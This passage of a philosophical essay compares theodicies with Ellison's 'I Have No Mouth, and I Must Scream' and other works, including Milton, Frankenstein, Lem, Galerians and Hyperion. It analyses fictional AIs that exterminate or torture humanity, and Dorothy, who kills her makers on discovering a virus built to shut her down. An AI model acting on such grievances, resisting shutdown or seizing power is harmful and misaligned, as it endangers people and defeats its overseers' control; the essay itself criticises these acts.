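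The word "constant" is necessary because if the pain halved every century, the total would never exceed twice the first century's suffering. A believer in hell could answer the objection this way, but only by accepting that the damned will one day feel almost nothing, which the traditional doctrine does not allow.

Augustine answered a simpler version of the objection, that it is unjust to punish a brief sin for ever, by saying that no court makes a sentence as short as the crime. Cicero lists eight penalties recognised by law, and perhaps only an eye for an eye could be over that quickly. A man may get hours of pain for kissing another man's wife, and a slave may spend years in chains for one word that provoked his master. Execution removes a criminal from society permanently. This refutes the idea that a punishment should take as long as the crime, but the modern objection is about how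 serious the crime was. The slave's years in chains also end, and most people today would still think the punishment monstrous.

Augustine also argued that Adam's sin was serious enough to deserve eternal punishment. Adam had enjoyed God's company, which made abandoning God more wicked, and by destroying a good that might have been eternal he came to deserve an eternal evil, as did all his descendants. Later theologians made the argument more general. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, held that an offence is graver the greater the person it offends, so an offence against an infinite God is in a way infinite. Since a finite creature cannot bear infinitely intense pain, he reasoned, its punishment has to be infinite in length. The American preacher Jonathan Edwards, in his sermon *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*, argued that the more lovely, honourable and authoritative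 someone is, the more people are obliged to love, honour and obey them. Because God is infinitely so, the obligation is infinite and any breach of it is infinitely wrong.

The argument for endless punishment is weakest where it assumes that a victim's greatness makes a crime worse. This idea came naturally to people who lived under kings, but few people now think that hitting a duke is worse than hitting his gardener. The argument also seems to make a small lie as bad as a massacre, since both would be infinite offences. Defenders can reply that worse sinners suffer more intensely, as in Dante's lower circles, but they then need to explain how one infinite offence can be worse than another.

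Another standard reply is that the damned go on sinning in hell, for example by hating God, and each new sin earns more punishment. If they incur new guilt as fast as punishment removes the old, their sentence never ends, even though every sin is finite. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defended this view in his *Theodicy* of 1710. But this makes hell endless only if the damned never stop sinning, and if they can't stop, God seems partly responsible for keeping them there. The view is also hard to reconcile with Augustine's picture of souls in hell tortured by "a fruitless repentance", since people who repent have at least begun to turn away from their sins.

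AM could not use either reply. It is very large but finite, so even on Edwards's principle an offence against it would be finite. The captives do not seem to have offended it, unless they inherited the guilt of the people who built it. They may hate AM now, but hating a torturer is not a sin in the way that hating a perfectly good God would be. AM also causes most of their bad behaviour, for instance by starving Benny until he attacks Gorrister and by feeding Ted's suspicion of the others. It can hardly cite violence it provoked as a reason to extend their punishment. Ted does take four victims away from AM, but AM had no right to them.

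AM shows no interest in what the captives deserve, and no amount of suffering would make it consider them to have atoned. Ted explains that AM spared the five for an everlasting punishment that would never reduce its hatred and would only keep it amused and practiced at hating.

### Death as the way out

Ower interprets Ted's killings as "Christ-like self-sacrifice". Ted sees that death is better than an eternity of torment and degradation, and he uses his last few seconds of freedom to kill Ellen, whom, according to Ower, Ted hates and despises.

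Harris-Fain also thinks of Christ's saying that nobody has greater love than a man who lays down his life for his friends, but he notes that Ted reverses this, because his friends die and he lives. Locke answers that a person can give up a life without ending it. Harris-Fain still insists that Ted is no Christ-figure, although the overview in the guide that reprints his essay describes him as identifying Ted with Christ. He sees Ted as a flawed human being whose courage other people could imitate. Ted could have had Ellen to himself once the other men were dead, but he cared enough about her to let her go. Ellison similarly called the story "a positive, humanistic, upbeat story" and thought Ted godlike for overcoming his paranoia.

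Diane Andrews Henningfeld, in another essay in the guide, objects that all this requires Ted to be sane. Earlier in the story he calls the other four scum and believes they have lined up against him. If he was in the same state in the ice cavern, he may simply have murdered them. Ted himself worries about this. He could not read Ellen's expression because the pain had twisted her face, but he thinks she might have been thanking him: "It's possible. Please." Henningfeld even doubts that the other four exist. George Slusser doubts Ted's motive, which he thinks could be "misguided love or disguised hate". He adds that Ted becomes one with AM when he decides the others must die and carries out his own decree.

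Hatred does not explain Ted's killings very well, because the cruellest thing he could do to an enemy in AM's caverns is leave him alive. Ellen also killed Nimdok, which suggests that she understood the plan and agreed with it, but we have only Ted's word for it. Harris-Fain thinks Ted is telling the story to himself, probably not for the first time and perhaps to relieve his guilt. A man doing that might well remember Ellen helping even if she hadn't. Slusser's comparison of Ted with AM is harder to dismiss, because even by Ted's own account he asked nobody's permission, although AM would have stopped him if he had paused to ask.

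If Ted is telling the truth, he killed the other four out of kindness, which is also why some annihilationists believe God ends the existence of the damned. Augustine would have disagreed that this was kind. In the eleventh book of *The City of God*, he claims that even the most wretched people would gladly choose endless misery over not existing. Ted took the opposite view after 109 years of torment. A universalist might object that death deprives people of the chance of rescue, but in Ellison's story everyone else is dead, so no one is left to rescue them.

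Ted says the four are safe at last, and nothing in the story hints at an afterlife in which AM could reach them. He had time to kill one more person before AM recovered, and he killed Ellen instead of himself.

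## The creature's anger at its maker

In Christian teaching, God is angry with the human beings he made because they disobey him. In Ellison's story, AM is instead angry with its human makers because of how they made it. Satan also hates his maker, but he cannot hurt God, so he goes after Adam and Eve. AM is far stronger than its makers and was able to kill them. By the end of the story it has one captive left, and all its anger falls on him.

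AM's complaint is a good deal older than computers. In John Milton's epic poem *Paradise Lost* (1667), Adam makes it to God.

### Adam's complaint and his own reply

In Book X of *Paradise Lost*, after God has sentenced him for eating the forbidden fruit, Adam lies alone on the cold ground at night and asks, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" He never agreed to exist, so he thinks it would be fair for God to turn him back into dust. He would gladly return everything he received, because the terms for keeping it were too hard for him. He thinks losing it all would be punishment enough, and he cannot see why God has added endless misery.

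Adam then answers himself in two ways. First, he should have refused God's terms when God proposed them, and he can't quibble over the conditions after accepting them and enjoying the benefits. Second, he imagines scolding a disobedient son who replies that he never asked to be born. Adam would not accept that excuse, and he thinks his own case is even weaker, because fathers beget children by natural necessity, while God chose to make Adam and made him to serve. The reward was a gift, so the punishment is for God to decide. Adam submits and calls his sentence fair.

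The first reply is poor, since Adam could hardly have turned down an offer before he existed. The second is better, because not having asked to be born does not excuse what a person does afterwards. But Adam had also complained about the size of the penalty, and a father who rightly rejects his son's excuse still has no right to punish him for ever. God's choice to create Adam can also count against God, since someone who deliberately makes a thinking being for his own purposes would seem to owe it more than someone who has a child by accident.

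Adam's submission does not last. A few lines later he worries that death may not end him. He reasons that God cannot be angry forever at a man who must die, because a deathless death is a contradiction that even God could not make real. He asks whether God would, "for anger's sake", stretch a finite man to infinity to satisfy a severity that can never be satisfied. He tells himself no, but then fears again that death may be endless misery, which is almost exactly what AM inflicts on Ted.

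Eve suggests that they have no children, or kill themselves, so that nobody inherits the curse. Adam refuses, partly because he thinks God is too wise to let them escape his anger that way. AM, by contrast, leaves its victims able to kill one another, which is how Ted saves the other four. Adam reminds Eve that they had expected to die at once, and that God pitied and clothed them even while he was judging them. Because his maker has looked after him, Adam can drop his complaint, and he and Eve return to the place of judgment to pray for forgiveness.

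### Frankenstein's creature

Mary Shelley took the epigraph of *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) from *Paradise Lost*, where Adam questions his maker. In the novel, a scientist named Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons him. The creature later finds a copy of *Paradise Lost*, reads it as a true history, and compares himself with its characters. He first likens himself to Adam, because neither has a link to any other being. But Adam was perfect, happy and under his creator's special care, while the creature is wretched, helpless and alone. The creature often thinks Satan is the better match, because he too feels bitter envy when he sees others happy. He later curses his maker, and the scholarly website Romantic Circles compares this curse with Adam's speech in Book X of the poem.

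The creature and his maker meet on a glacier near Mont Blanc. "I ought to be thy Adam, but I am rather the fallen angel", the creature tells Victor, and he says Victor drove him from joy although he had done nothing wrong. Romantic Circles' editorial note *I ought to be thy Adam* points out that few of Milton's readers would accept a Satan more sinned against than sinning, though Mary's husband, the poet Percy Shelley, took that view in an 1821 essay. In the usual reading, God throws Satan out after he rebels, whereas the creature says that his own exile came first and made him wicked.

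The creature argues to Victor that a maker and his creature have duties to each other. He promises to be mild and obedient to his "natural lord and king" if Victor will do his part. Adam thought that God had rights over him because God made him, and the creature thinks that being made also gives him rights against Victor. He expects justice and affection from Victor before anyone else, and he says that other people "owe me nothing". He says he will be good again if Victor makes him happy.

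Victor has been calling the creature a devil and trying to kill him. But as he follows him across the ice, Victor feels for the first time that a creator has duties, and that he should have made the creature happy before complaining of his wickedness. Adam had imagined himself as a father who rejects his son's excuse. Victor, in that father's position, finds some merit in the excuse.

By this time, though, the creature has already taken some of his revenge. In chapter 16 he recalls a night when he cursed Victor Frankenstein for giving him life and could have destroyed a cottage and everyone in it with pleasure. Later, in Shmoop's *Frankenstein Full Text*, he seizes Victor's young brother William, who warns that his father, M. Frankenstein, will punish him. The creature strangles William to get at Victor, who he knows wronged him, and exults that the death will bring Victor despair. William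 had done the creature no harm and, by the creature's own later reckoning, owed him nothing.

### What AM has against people

In its speech in neon letters, as *IF* printed it, AM says how much it hates people but not why. Ted gives the reason, saying that AM entered his mind to make him understand. People had given AM a mind without meaning to, and had left it nothing to do with its thoughts. In its rage it killed almost everyone, but it was still trapped. According to Ted, it decided only then to keep five people for revenge.

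Ted also blames "the innate loathing" that machines have always had for the weak, soft creatures who build them. This undermines the first explanation, because if the loathing is innate, AM would have hated people however well they treated it.

AM also seems to have found plenty to do with its thoughts. It has designed a hurricane bird, staged a choir of archangels and studied five people closely for over a century. But nearly everything Ted sees it do is meant to torment them. At the end, Ted says that he can still dream, wonder and lament. He had said that AM could not wonder, so even as a jelly he has an ability that AM lacks.

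Ellison was sympathetic to AM up to a point. In *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (Toperzer, 2013), which is about the computer game, he compared AM to "the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention". Its makers had programmed it only for war and had passed on all their own flaws. The comparison makes AM easier to pity, but its makers had little chance to love it. In Gorrister's account, by the time people called AM a menace, it was already too late to stop it. Unlike Victor, who knew that he had made a living being and abandoned it, AM's builders may not have known that it was conscious.

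In the same interview Ellison said that he modelled AM on the universe, which he saw as random and indifferent to everyone. A person may win the lottery one day and get colon cancer the next. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of AM as an unloved child, because an indifferent universe holds no grudges and AM is obsessed with its captives. Randomness fits AM's choice of victims better, since Ellison told Toperzer that he never said why AM picked those five.

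### Envy of life and death

Ower thinks AM's loathing, which Ted calls innate, is really displaced envy mixed with a sense of inferiority. In his account, the body gives people several ways out of the isolation of being a separate mind. Sex draws them into caring about one another. Imagination, which he also traces to the body, lets them reach towards things they do not have, as when the starving captives dream of food. Death breaks down the barrier between the individual and the rest of the universe. AM has none of these escapes, so it mimics bodily functions out of spite and degrades the captives' sexual lives.

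Ower argues that AM envies people most of all for their ability to die. He sees this envy in AM's fury when four captives escape it by dying, and in the body it gives Ted, which leaves him as unable as AM to escape through life or death. He also interprets AM's habit of cutting out pieces of its own circuitry as a frustrated wish to destroy itself.

Some of this evidence has simpler explanations. Ted thinks AM scraps its old parts because it wants to be perfect. When the others die, he says that someone has taken AM's toys, and a child whose toys are taken can be furious without envying them. The captives also give little support to the idea that sex civilises people. Two of the men do carry Ellen for a while on a seat made of their locked hands, but when she cries over Benny, Gorrister slaps her and kicks her in the side.

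Still, Ower is not alone in thinking that AM wants what people have. In *Deus ex Machina*, a study of religion and artificial intelligence in two computer games, Rupcic (2024) finds much the same resentment in the AM of the 1995 game. This AM is conscious but cannot live as people do, and Rupcic thinks it suffers most from knowing that it cannot end its own existence.

Envy would also explain why AM torments people who may have had nothing to do with building it. A person can envy someone who has never harmed them, just for having something good, and all five captives have human lives that AM cannot have. Divine wrath is supposed to answer a wrong, but if AM hates the captives for having those lives, they have done nothing for it to punish.

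### Dorothy learns about God

The makers in *Galerians*, a Japanese horror game from 1999, try to keep their computer obedient by teaching it religion. In Rupcic's account, Albert Steiner and his partner, Pascalle, design a self-replicating artificial intelligence called Dorothy to help humanity. She grows too fast for them to control, and she asks why she should serve people, whom she considers inferior. They answer that humans must accept God's authority because God created them, and that Dorothy must obey her own makers for the same reason.

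Adam accepts a very similar argument in *Paradise Lost*. Dorothy becomes obsessed with God and decides she should have creatures of her own. She experiments with new forms of life and produces the Galerians, a supposedly superior human race with great strength and powers such as telepathy and telekinesis. She calls them her children, but Rupcic says she thinks of herself more as their god than as their mother. She also takes over a city and sets out to exterminate ordinary humans.

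If makers have authority over what they make, Dorothy may rule the Galerians, but she should also keep obeying Steiner and Pascalle, who made her. She could reply that authority belongs to whoever is superior. God is a poor example for deciding between these rules, because he is supposed to be both the maker of human beings and greater than they are, while Dorothy's makers are only her makers. Under her own rule, she would also have to obey any Galerian she produced who was cleverer than she is. Frankenstein's creature eventually adopts the same rule. On the glacier he reminds Victor that he is the stronger of the two but still offers to obey him. Later, after Victor has broken a promise to make him a companion, he announces, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!"

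Dorothy has one grievance that AM lacks. Her makers created a virus that could destroy her and hid it in the mind of Pascalle's daughter, Lilia. When Dorothy finds out, she kills the two scientists and members of their families, and kidnaps Steiner's son Rion, the game's hero. She looks for Lilia but cannot find her. Steiner and Pascalle could say that they needed protection from a machine they could no longer control. Still, they had prepared to kill Dorothy, which gave her a reason to see them as enemies, though not to kill their relatives.

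Rupcic argues that Dorothy acts from misguided benevolence, while AM acts from hatred. This may be true of Dorothy's plans for a new humanity, but it does not fit the murder of two families, which Rupcic also describes as part of a plan of revenge.

### Does AM's grievance justify the punishment?

AM never argues its case, but Ted's account of it suggests an argument along these lines:

1. Makers owe something to the thinking beings they make.
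2. AM's makers did not give it what they owed.
3. So they wronged AM.
4. So AM may punish human beings as it does.

The first step is plausible, since a person who makes something that can suffer should presumably not leave it to suffer for no reason. Victor comes to accept this step, and most people believe something similar about parents. Stanisław Lem's story "Non Serviam" is about the opposite question, what created beings owe their maker.

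The second and third steps are shakier, because AM's builders did not know they were making a conscious being. They were certainly reckless, since they filled a planet with war machinery and kept adding to it without knowing what it might become. But it is not clear that someone can neglect a duty to a being they have no reason to think exists. Their duty would be clearer once they noticed AM was conscious, and AM seems to have given them very little time after that.

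The fourth step still does not follow. Victims do not usually set the sentence, though AM can say that no courts are left, because it killed all the judges. It matters more who is punished, how much, and what the punishment is for.

When AM killed nearly everyone, it killed its inventors, who owed it something, along with anyone who might have been willing to help it. The creature's murder of William is cruel but does at least hurt Victor, whereas AM cannot hurt its inventors by torturing Gorrister because they are all dead.

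The endless torment AM inflicts eventually exceeds anything a finite wrong could deserve. AM's own confinement could also last forever, but that wouldn't justify an endless sentence, because what people deserve depends partly on what they knew and intended, and AM's builders did not mean to trap anyone. The torments don't match AM's own suffering either, since AM is frustrated and alone, but nobody starves it or burns out its eyes. It had also killed billions of people before it began tormenting the five, and it doesn't seem to count those deaths towards the punishment it thinks humans deserve.

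The punishment also has no clear purpose. Punishment may give wrongdoers what they deserve, discourage others, reform the offender or prevent another offence. AM has left nobody else to discourage. Its five starving captives are not going to build another AM, and their treatment has made them worse instead of better. AM does not insist on respect either. Ted says they can call it anything they like, as long as they don't try to escape. Frankenstein's creature tells Victor how to end the revenge, but AM sets no terms, and it may have killed everyone who could have met them.

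### Can the five inherit the guilt?

AM might still claim that the captives share the guilt of the people who built it. Exodus 20:5, in which God punishes children for their fathers' sins, would give that claim some support. But the captives were already alive during the war, and nothing in the story makes them the builders' children. The verse also extends punishment only to the fourth generation, or roughly a hundred years, and AM had tormented the captives for longer than that before the story opens. The comparison is rough because the verse concerns successive generations, while AM torments the same five people throughout.

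The verse goes on to describe the people concerned as those who hate God, and some interpreters take this to mean that God punishes only the children who repeat their fathers' sins. In the Book of Ezekiel, God also states the opposite principle, that a son will not bear his father's guilt and that the person who sins is the one who will die.

Milton's Adam worries about the same question in *Paradise Lost*, asking why all mankind should suffer for one man's fault if they are guiltless. He answers that they will not be guiltless, because only people with depraved minds and wills can descend from him, and they will want to sin as he did. On this view, God punishes Adam's descendants for what they are like as well as for what Adam did. The doctrine is still harsh, since they do not choose to inherit a corrupt will.

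AM could make a similar argument about human beings, who as a species tend to build machines to kill one another. But Adam's answer works only if everyone is corrupt, and Gorrister had marched for peace. AM punished him by destroying the part of him that had cared enough to do it.

Ted sometimes talks as if he accepts a share of the blame. He says of AM, "We had given him sentience," and near the end he speaks of AM, "whom we created because our time was badly spent". Nothing suggests that he worked on the machine himself. He seems to use "we" to mean humanity, much as people say "we" started a war that their government started.

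This way of talking is partly justified. The citizens of a country may owe compensation for a wrong that most of them had no part in, and pay it through their taxes. If AM's captives came from the countries that built the war computers, they might have owed it some help on the same principle. But such a debt does not make each citizen guilty of a crime, and nobody could fairly imprison a taxpayer for it. The five captives might have owed AM an effort to find it something better to do, if they could have done anything, but Ted never mentions AM asking them to try.

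## Whether the suffering is ever justified

AM's grievance explains why it torments its captives, but an explanation only gives the cause of an act. A justification has to show that the act was right, or at least permissible. An excuse admits that the act was wrong but removes some of the blame, for instance because the person who did it was insane. Ellison explains AM's cruelty in some detail and partly excuses it, since its builders designed it for war, but he never justifies it. Rupcic's argument that AM remakes its captives in its own image, by forcing on them a suffering that mirrors its own despair, gives AM a plausible motive but no defence.

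A theodicy has to give a good reason why a perfect being would allow suffering. It cannot excuse that being as insane, misinformed or badly programmed, because a perfect being cannot be any of these. Science fiction writers have applied most of the usual reasons to gods they invented.

### Free will and a creator who keeps quiet

According to the free will theodicy, people cause much of the world's suffering by misusing a freedom that is worth having. God could have made well-behaved puppets, but a world in which people freely love one another is better, and he cannot both give them real freedom and guarantee that they will use it well. Mackie replied that if someone can freely do right once, there is no contradiction in someone freely doing right every time, so an all-powerful God could have created only people who always do. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga answered in the 1970s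 that God does not control what people would freely choose, so it might be that anyone he could create would go wrong at least once.

Even if Plantinga is right, God could let people make their own choices and still limit the damage. Parents who want a child to learn to make decisions still take away a knife. A believer in the world of Ellison's story could say that God let people build AM out of respect for their freedom, but that would not explain why he let it run for 109 years. Cancer and earthquakes are also hard to explain this way, since nobody chooses them.

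Theologians also use freedom to explain why God does not make his existence obvious. If he did, people might obey him only out of fear or self-interest. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined creatures whose maker stays hidden in "Non Serviam", from *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), his collection of reviews of imaginary books. The title is Latin for "I will not serve", a phrase traditionally attributed to Satan. The imaginary book's author, Professor Dobb, breeds conscious beings called personoids inside a computer. They know nothing of his world, and he listens without interfering as they argue about whether anybody made them and what they would owe their maker.

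One personoid reasons that an all-powerful creator could have made personoids certain of his existence. He did not, so if he exists he must have thought certainty unnecessary, and it would be unjust of him to punish anyone for doubting. If he was unable to make them certain, he might deserve pity and even love, but none of their theologies allows for such a god. The personoid concludes that they should serve only themselves.

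Dobb agrees. He could add an afterlife to the program, reward the personoids who believed in him and torment the others, but he thinks it would be shameless to demand love or thanks for having made them. He won't even consider eternal punishment, because he is not that much of a monster. He also admits that he will have to end their world when his university one day refuses to pay for the electricity. He means to put this off as long as he can and takes no credit for it.

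The personoid's argument suggests that a god who hides to protect people's freedom cannot fairly punish those who fail to find him, since his hiding causes their doubt. It does not refute the idea that God hides for this reason. Milton's Adam finally accepts that his maker could set the terms, but Dobb, who is himself a maker, doesn't think this entitles him to anything.

### Growth through suffering

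The British philosopher John Hick defended the soul-making theodicy in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He took the term from the poet John Keats, who suggested in a letter of 1819 that people should call the world a vale of soul-making instead of a vale of tears. (AM's captives pass through "the vale of tears" on their way to the ice.)

Hick thought that God made human beings immature and put them in a world where they could become good by their own efforts, because goodness gained through struggle is worth more than the innocence they started with. In a world without pain, knives would not cut and falls would not hurt. Nobody could harm anyone, so there would be no need for courage or kindness. Hick complained that critics of God seem to expect the world to be like a comfortable cage built for a pet.

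John Hick admitted that suffering often crushes people instead of improving them, and that there is far more of it than growth seems to require. He called this a mystery, but suggested that even the unfairness might have a use, because we would have no reason to feel sorry for people who suffered only as much as they deserved or as much as was good for them. He also believed that soul-making continues after death until everyone has become what God wanted. One person in endless torment would have ruined his theodicy, because that person's suffering would never lead to anything.

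Life in AM's caverns makes most of the people there worse. Benny has lost his mind, and Gorrister has lost his conscience. Harris-Fain says life inside AM is hell rather than purgatory, where people suffer but eventually get out. AM seems to agree, because as it leaves Ted's mind it murmurs "to hell with you" and then brightly adds that he is already there.

The 1995 computer game moves the story towards purgatory. David Sears, who wrote it with Ellison, asked him why AM had saved these five in particular, and the two invented a past for each. Gorrister feels guilty for putting his wife in a mental institution. Benny is now a former army officer who killed his own men when they fell short of his standards. Ted was a con man who seduced rich women for their money. Nimdok was a Nazi doctor who handed over his own Jewish parents, and AM uses his research to keep the captives alive and reshape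 their bodies. Only Ellen did nothing wrong. A man in yellow raped her in a lift, and she has been terrified of yellow and closed spaces ever since.

AM sends each captive alone into a scenario built around this past. The player can make them behave well or badly, and a "spiritual barometer" tracks their conduct. If the player chooses well, Benny dies in place of a mutant child whom villagers have chosen by lottery as a sacrifice to AM. Ellen fights back against her rapist. Nimdok helps the prisoners of a concentration camp escape and gives them control of a golem, which they use to kill him. One captive then enters AM's mind. If everything goes well, the captive shuts AM down, and 750 people hibernating on the Moon wake up to start again. But in five of the seven endings, the last captive becomes a helpless jelly, like Ted in the story. Ellison insisted years later that nobody could win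 the game and that a player could at most lose nobly.

The captives become better people, but this gives little support to the soul-making theodicy. They improve during the scenarios, and the 109 years of torture beforehand seem to have contributed nothing. AM also cannot justify the torture by pointing to an improvement that it was trying to prevent. It designs the scenarios to hurt the captives, and the Russian and Chinese computers that it absorbed secretly help them.

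God is supposed to intend the growth, so a believer can set that last objection aside. The cases of Nimdok and Ellen are harder to answer. Facing what he did may make Nimdok a better man, but that can't be why his victims suffered, unless they were only a means to his moral education. Ellen comes out braver, but nobody would say that this made it permissible to let the man into the lift.

### Pain for the sake of pleasure

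Another theodicy is that people could not enjoy or even recognise pleasure if they had never felt pain. Mackie answered that a very small amount of pain would then be enough. If everything in the world were red, people might not notice the colour, but one speck of another colour would make it noticeable. It is also doubtful that pleasure depends on pain at all, since babies seem to enjoy sweet things well before they have had much to compare them with.

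Ellison explored this idea sympathetically in "Paingod", published in *Fantastic* in June 1964, according to Casual Debris' *Harlan Ellison, Paingod and Other Delusions* (2025). The Ethos, who rule the universe, have appointed a being called Trente to distribute pain. They chose him because his race feels no emotion, according to Loftus, who reviewed the story for Ellison's website. This makes him a little like Augustine's God, who punishes without any disturbance of mind, but Trente sends pain whether or not anyone deserves it. Even spiders, slugs and slime receive it, as Science Fiction Though the Decades' *1965* (2016) points out.

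In *Paingod and Other Delusions by Harlan Ellison* (2012), Trente begins to feel concern after thousands of years. He wants to know what the pain is for, though he expects to lose his position over it. He enters the body of an alcoholic who has just died in an alley near the Los Angeles bus station and visits Colin Marshack, a failed sculptor whom he has just hurt. This time he gives Marshack pleasure. Marshack creates the best statue of his life, then immediately turns to drink and despair. Trente concludes that pleasure cannot exist without pain, or beauty without misery, and decides to send out more pain than before.

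Science Fiction Though the Decades takes this as a reminder of the benefits of pain, but Loftus calls the lesson trite, and he seems right. Marshack already had plenty of pain but lacked pleasure, so his case suggests, if anything, that Trente should have handed out more pleasure. The theory also fails to explain the slugs, which presumably don't appreciate the contrast between pain and pleasure.

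In the 1965 book version, Marshack listens to a racist ranting in the street and wonders why anyone allows such hideousness to exist. This is the closest the story comes to questioning Trente's job, and Ellison cut the page when he reprinted the story in *Deathbird Stories* ten years later. Loftus is right that the plot doesn't need it, but in it a human asks the question that Trente came to Earth to answer. Trente's discovery about beauty would be a strange answer to give the people the racist hated.

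### Reasons beyond human understanding

Sceptical theists argue that if God has good reasons for allowing suffering, human beings should not expect to be able to see them, so failing to see them is not much evidence that they don't exist. They do not try to say what those reasons are. Looking round a room can show that there is no elephant in it, but not that there are no germs. In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe asked what could justify the death of a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days with nobody to see it. Stephen Wykstra replied that people understand God's purposes about as well as a month-old baby understands its parents'.

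The trouble with this reply is that it may make people sceptical about too much. If nobody can tell whether an apparently pointless evil serves some hidden good, a passer-by cannot tell whether it would be better to let a child drown. Sceptical theists answer that people have to act on the reasons they know about. But believers also rely on God to keep his promises, and for all a sceptical theist can tell, he may have an excellent reason for breaking them. (The philosopher John Danaher has raised a similar difficulty for some arguments about dangerous AI.)

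In Ellison's "The Deathbird", first published in Fantasy and Science Fiction in 1973, a man learns God's reasons. Nathan Stack wakes on a dying Earth after a quarter of a million years asleep, and a shadowy creature called Snake leads him up a mountain to God's home. Stack is Adam, in the latest of several hundred lives, and Snake is the serpent from Genesis. In Loftus's summary of the premise, the serpent is a hero whose reputation suffered because God handled the publicity.

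As Stack climbs the mountain, he keeps asking what is happening to him, and Snake keeps telling him that he will understand everything before it ends. A believer might say much the same to someone in pain. Stack then goes through dozens of torments, including one in which he becomes another kind of animal and feels its bones crack. He finally learns that God is mad, and has been "from the first", and that there is no hidden purpose behind what he suffered.

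Snake's people, who design worlds, lost the Earth to the mad god in arbitration. The judges were a race with a perfect reputation for fairness, and they would have destroyed themselves if anyone had questioned one of their decisions. Snake's people therefore gave up the planet, but they left Snake behind to give humans the wisdom to defeat the god. Stack says that the judges must have been mad to hand over the world and Snake's people mad to allow it, and Snake has no answer.

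Stack's complaint is the problem of evil again. God's madness explains his cruelty, but wise and kindly beings knew what he would do and still let him have the Earth, so now they need a theodicy. Stack's best answer is that perhaps it was supposed to be like this, and a moment later Snake says the same thing back to him.

God appears as a burning bush, as AM does, but behind this effect Stack finds a tired old man wandering in a forest and begging, like a child at bedtime, to go on playing. Harris-Fain compares him with AM, which also grows more childish. Stack could kill God with a wave of the hand, but decides that it is too late for revenge and lets him go. His pity makes sense because God's madness partly excuses him, but that madness also shows how different this character is from the God whom theodicies try to defend.

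Stack then ends the Earth's pain by letting it die. Ellison prepares for this with two other deaths. Stack once gave his dying mother the injection she asked for, and a true essay in the middle of the story describes how Ellison held his sick dog, Ahbhu, while a vet put him down. According to *Paingod and Other Delusions by Harlan Ellison*, he observed in his 1975 introduction to a new edition of the *Paingod* collection that losing a pet hurts people more than the deaths of thousands of strangers. Like Ted, who ends the suffering of his four companions, Stack finds no reason for the suffering and thinks it kinder to end it than to keep looking for one.

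### Human pain as bait

In Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the suffering has an understandable purpose. A society of artificial intelligences called the TechnoCore wants to build an ultimate intelligence, in effect a god. In the distant future it succeeds, and the machine god is at war with another god that has grown out of human consciousness. Part of this rival, known as Empathy, does not want to fight and has fled back through time to hide among human beings. The machine god sends a monster covered in blades, the Shrike, after it. The Shrike impales people on a steel tree, where they suffer without dying, and their pain is supposed to lure Empathy out of hiding.

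The plan could only work on a compassionate god, since an indifferent one would ignore the screams. It also requires no hatred: AM torments people because it wants them to suffer, while the machine god would presumably use another method if one worked better. Its victims are no better off for that, and the plan does not justify their treatment, because its purpose is to defeat compassion.

A better purpose might not be enough either, because the people on the Shrike's tree never consented to their suffering. Most theodicies would be easier to accept if the people who suffered had agreed to it beforehand. Simmons contrasts these victims with Father Duré, a priest whose body carries a parasite that revives him whenever he dies and would gradually destroy his mind. To resist it, he nails himself to a tree that gives off huge electric shocks, and he spends seven years dying and coming back to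 life. He may suffer as much as the Shrike's victims do, but he chose to, for a reason of his own.

### If God were evil

In "The Evil-God Challenge" (2010), the British philosopher Stephen Law used the kind of god that Lactantius had dismissed. He asks readers to imagine one who is all-powerful, all-knowing and completely evil. Nearly everyone finds this absurd, and the obvious reason is that the world has too much good in it. People fall in love, children laugh, and strangers help one another. Law asks why, if this good is enough to refute an evil god, the evil in the world is not enough to refute a good one.

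Someone who wanted to defend the evil god could adapt the usual theodicies.

| Defence | Why a good God allows evil | Why an evil god allows good |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | People must be free to do wrong if their goodness is to be their own | People must be free to do right if their wickedness is to be their own |
| Character | Hardship teaches courage and compassion | Other people's good fortune teaches envy |
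| Contrast | Pain makes pleasure possible | Pleasure makes later pain worse |
| Human ignorance | His reasons may be beyond human understanding | His reasons may be beyond human understanding |

Law believes in neither god. He argues that if the right-hand column sounds like special pleading, so should the middle one, and that believers should explain why believing in a good God is much more reasonable than believing in an evil one.

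Some reply that an evil god is impossible, because an all-knowing being would know what was good and, having no weaknesses, would have no motive to do anything else. Law answers that people who had never heard this argument would still reject the evil god as soon as they looked around them, so the good in the world must be enough reason to reject it. That seems right, but a believer who had an independent proof of God's goodness could accept that the world seems to count against it and still trust the proof. Many of the familiar arguments for God don't supply such a proof, since the maker of the universe could be powerful and clever without being kind.

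Law's problem does not apply to AM, because AM is evil but limited. Any good that happens in the caverns, such as four captives escaping through death, may only be something AM failed to prevent. Rabbi Kushner's God is also limited, but good. Either kind of limited god is easier to reconcile with the facts than an unlimited one.

AM also makes the right-hand column of the table more plausible. The canned food torments the captives only because they hope to eat it, so a cruel being can have a use for hope.

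Even so, the caverns look very much as though something cruel runs them, and the ordinary world does not. This supports the common-sense view that there is no evil god, though Law could then ask whether the ordinary world looks as though someone perfectly good runs it. AM may also be a poor guide to what an evil god would do, because by killing nearly everyone it lost billions of possible victims and all their descendants. A cleverer tormentor would have kept them alive and just happy enough to go on having children, and its world would have looked much more like ours.

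### Refusing the answer

Some people reject the whole search for a justification. In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about a five-year-old girl whose parents shut her in a freezing outhouse all night, and about a general who set his dogs on a small boy and made the boy's mother watch them tear him apart. Ivan is prepared to believe that a great harmony at the end of time will make sense of all this, but he wants no part in it. He says the mother can forgive the general for her own suffering but has no right to forgive him for her son's. Harmony is not worth the torture of children, he says, and he respectfully returns his ticket. When he asks whether Alyosha would agree to torture one child to death if it would make everyone happy for ever, Alyosha says he would not.

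Harris-Fain opens his essay on AM with Ivan's remark, from the same conversation, that if the devil is a human invention, people made him in their own image. The remark fits AM rather well. Ivan's case against God is harder to answer than Mackie's because Ivan can grant that a theodicy is true and still refuse it, so better proof that the suffering was necessary would not change his mind.

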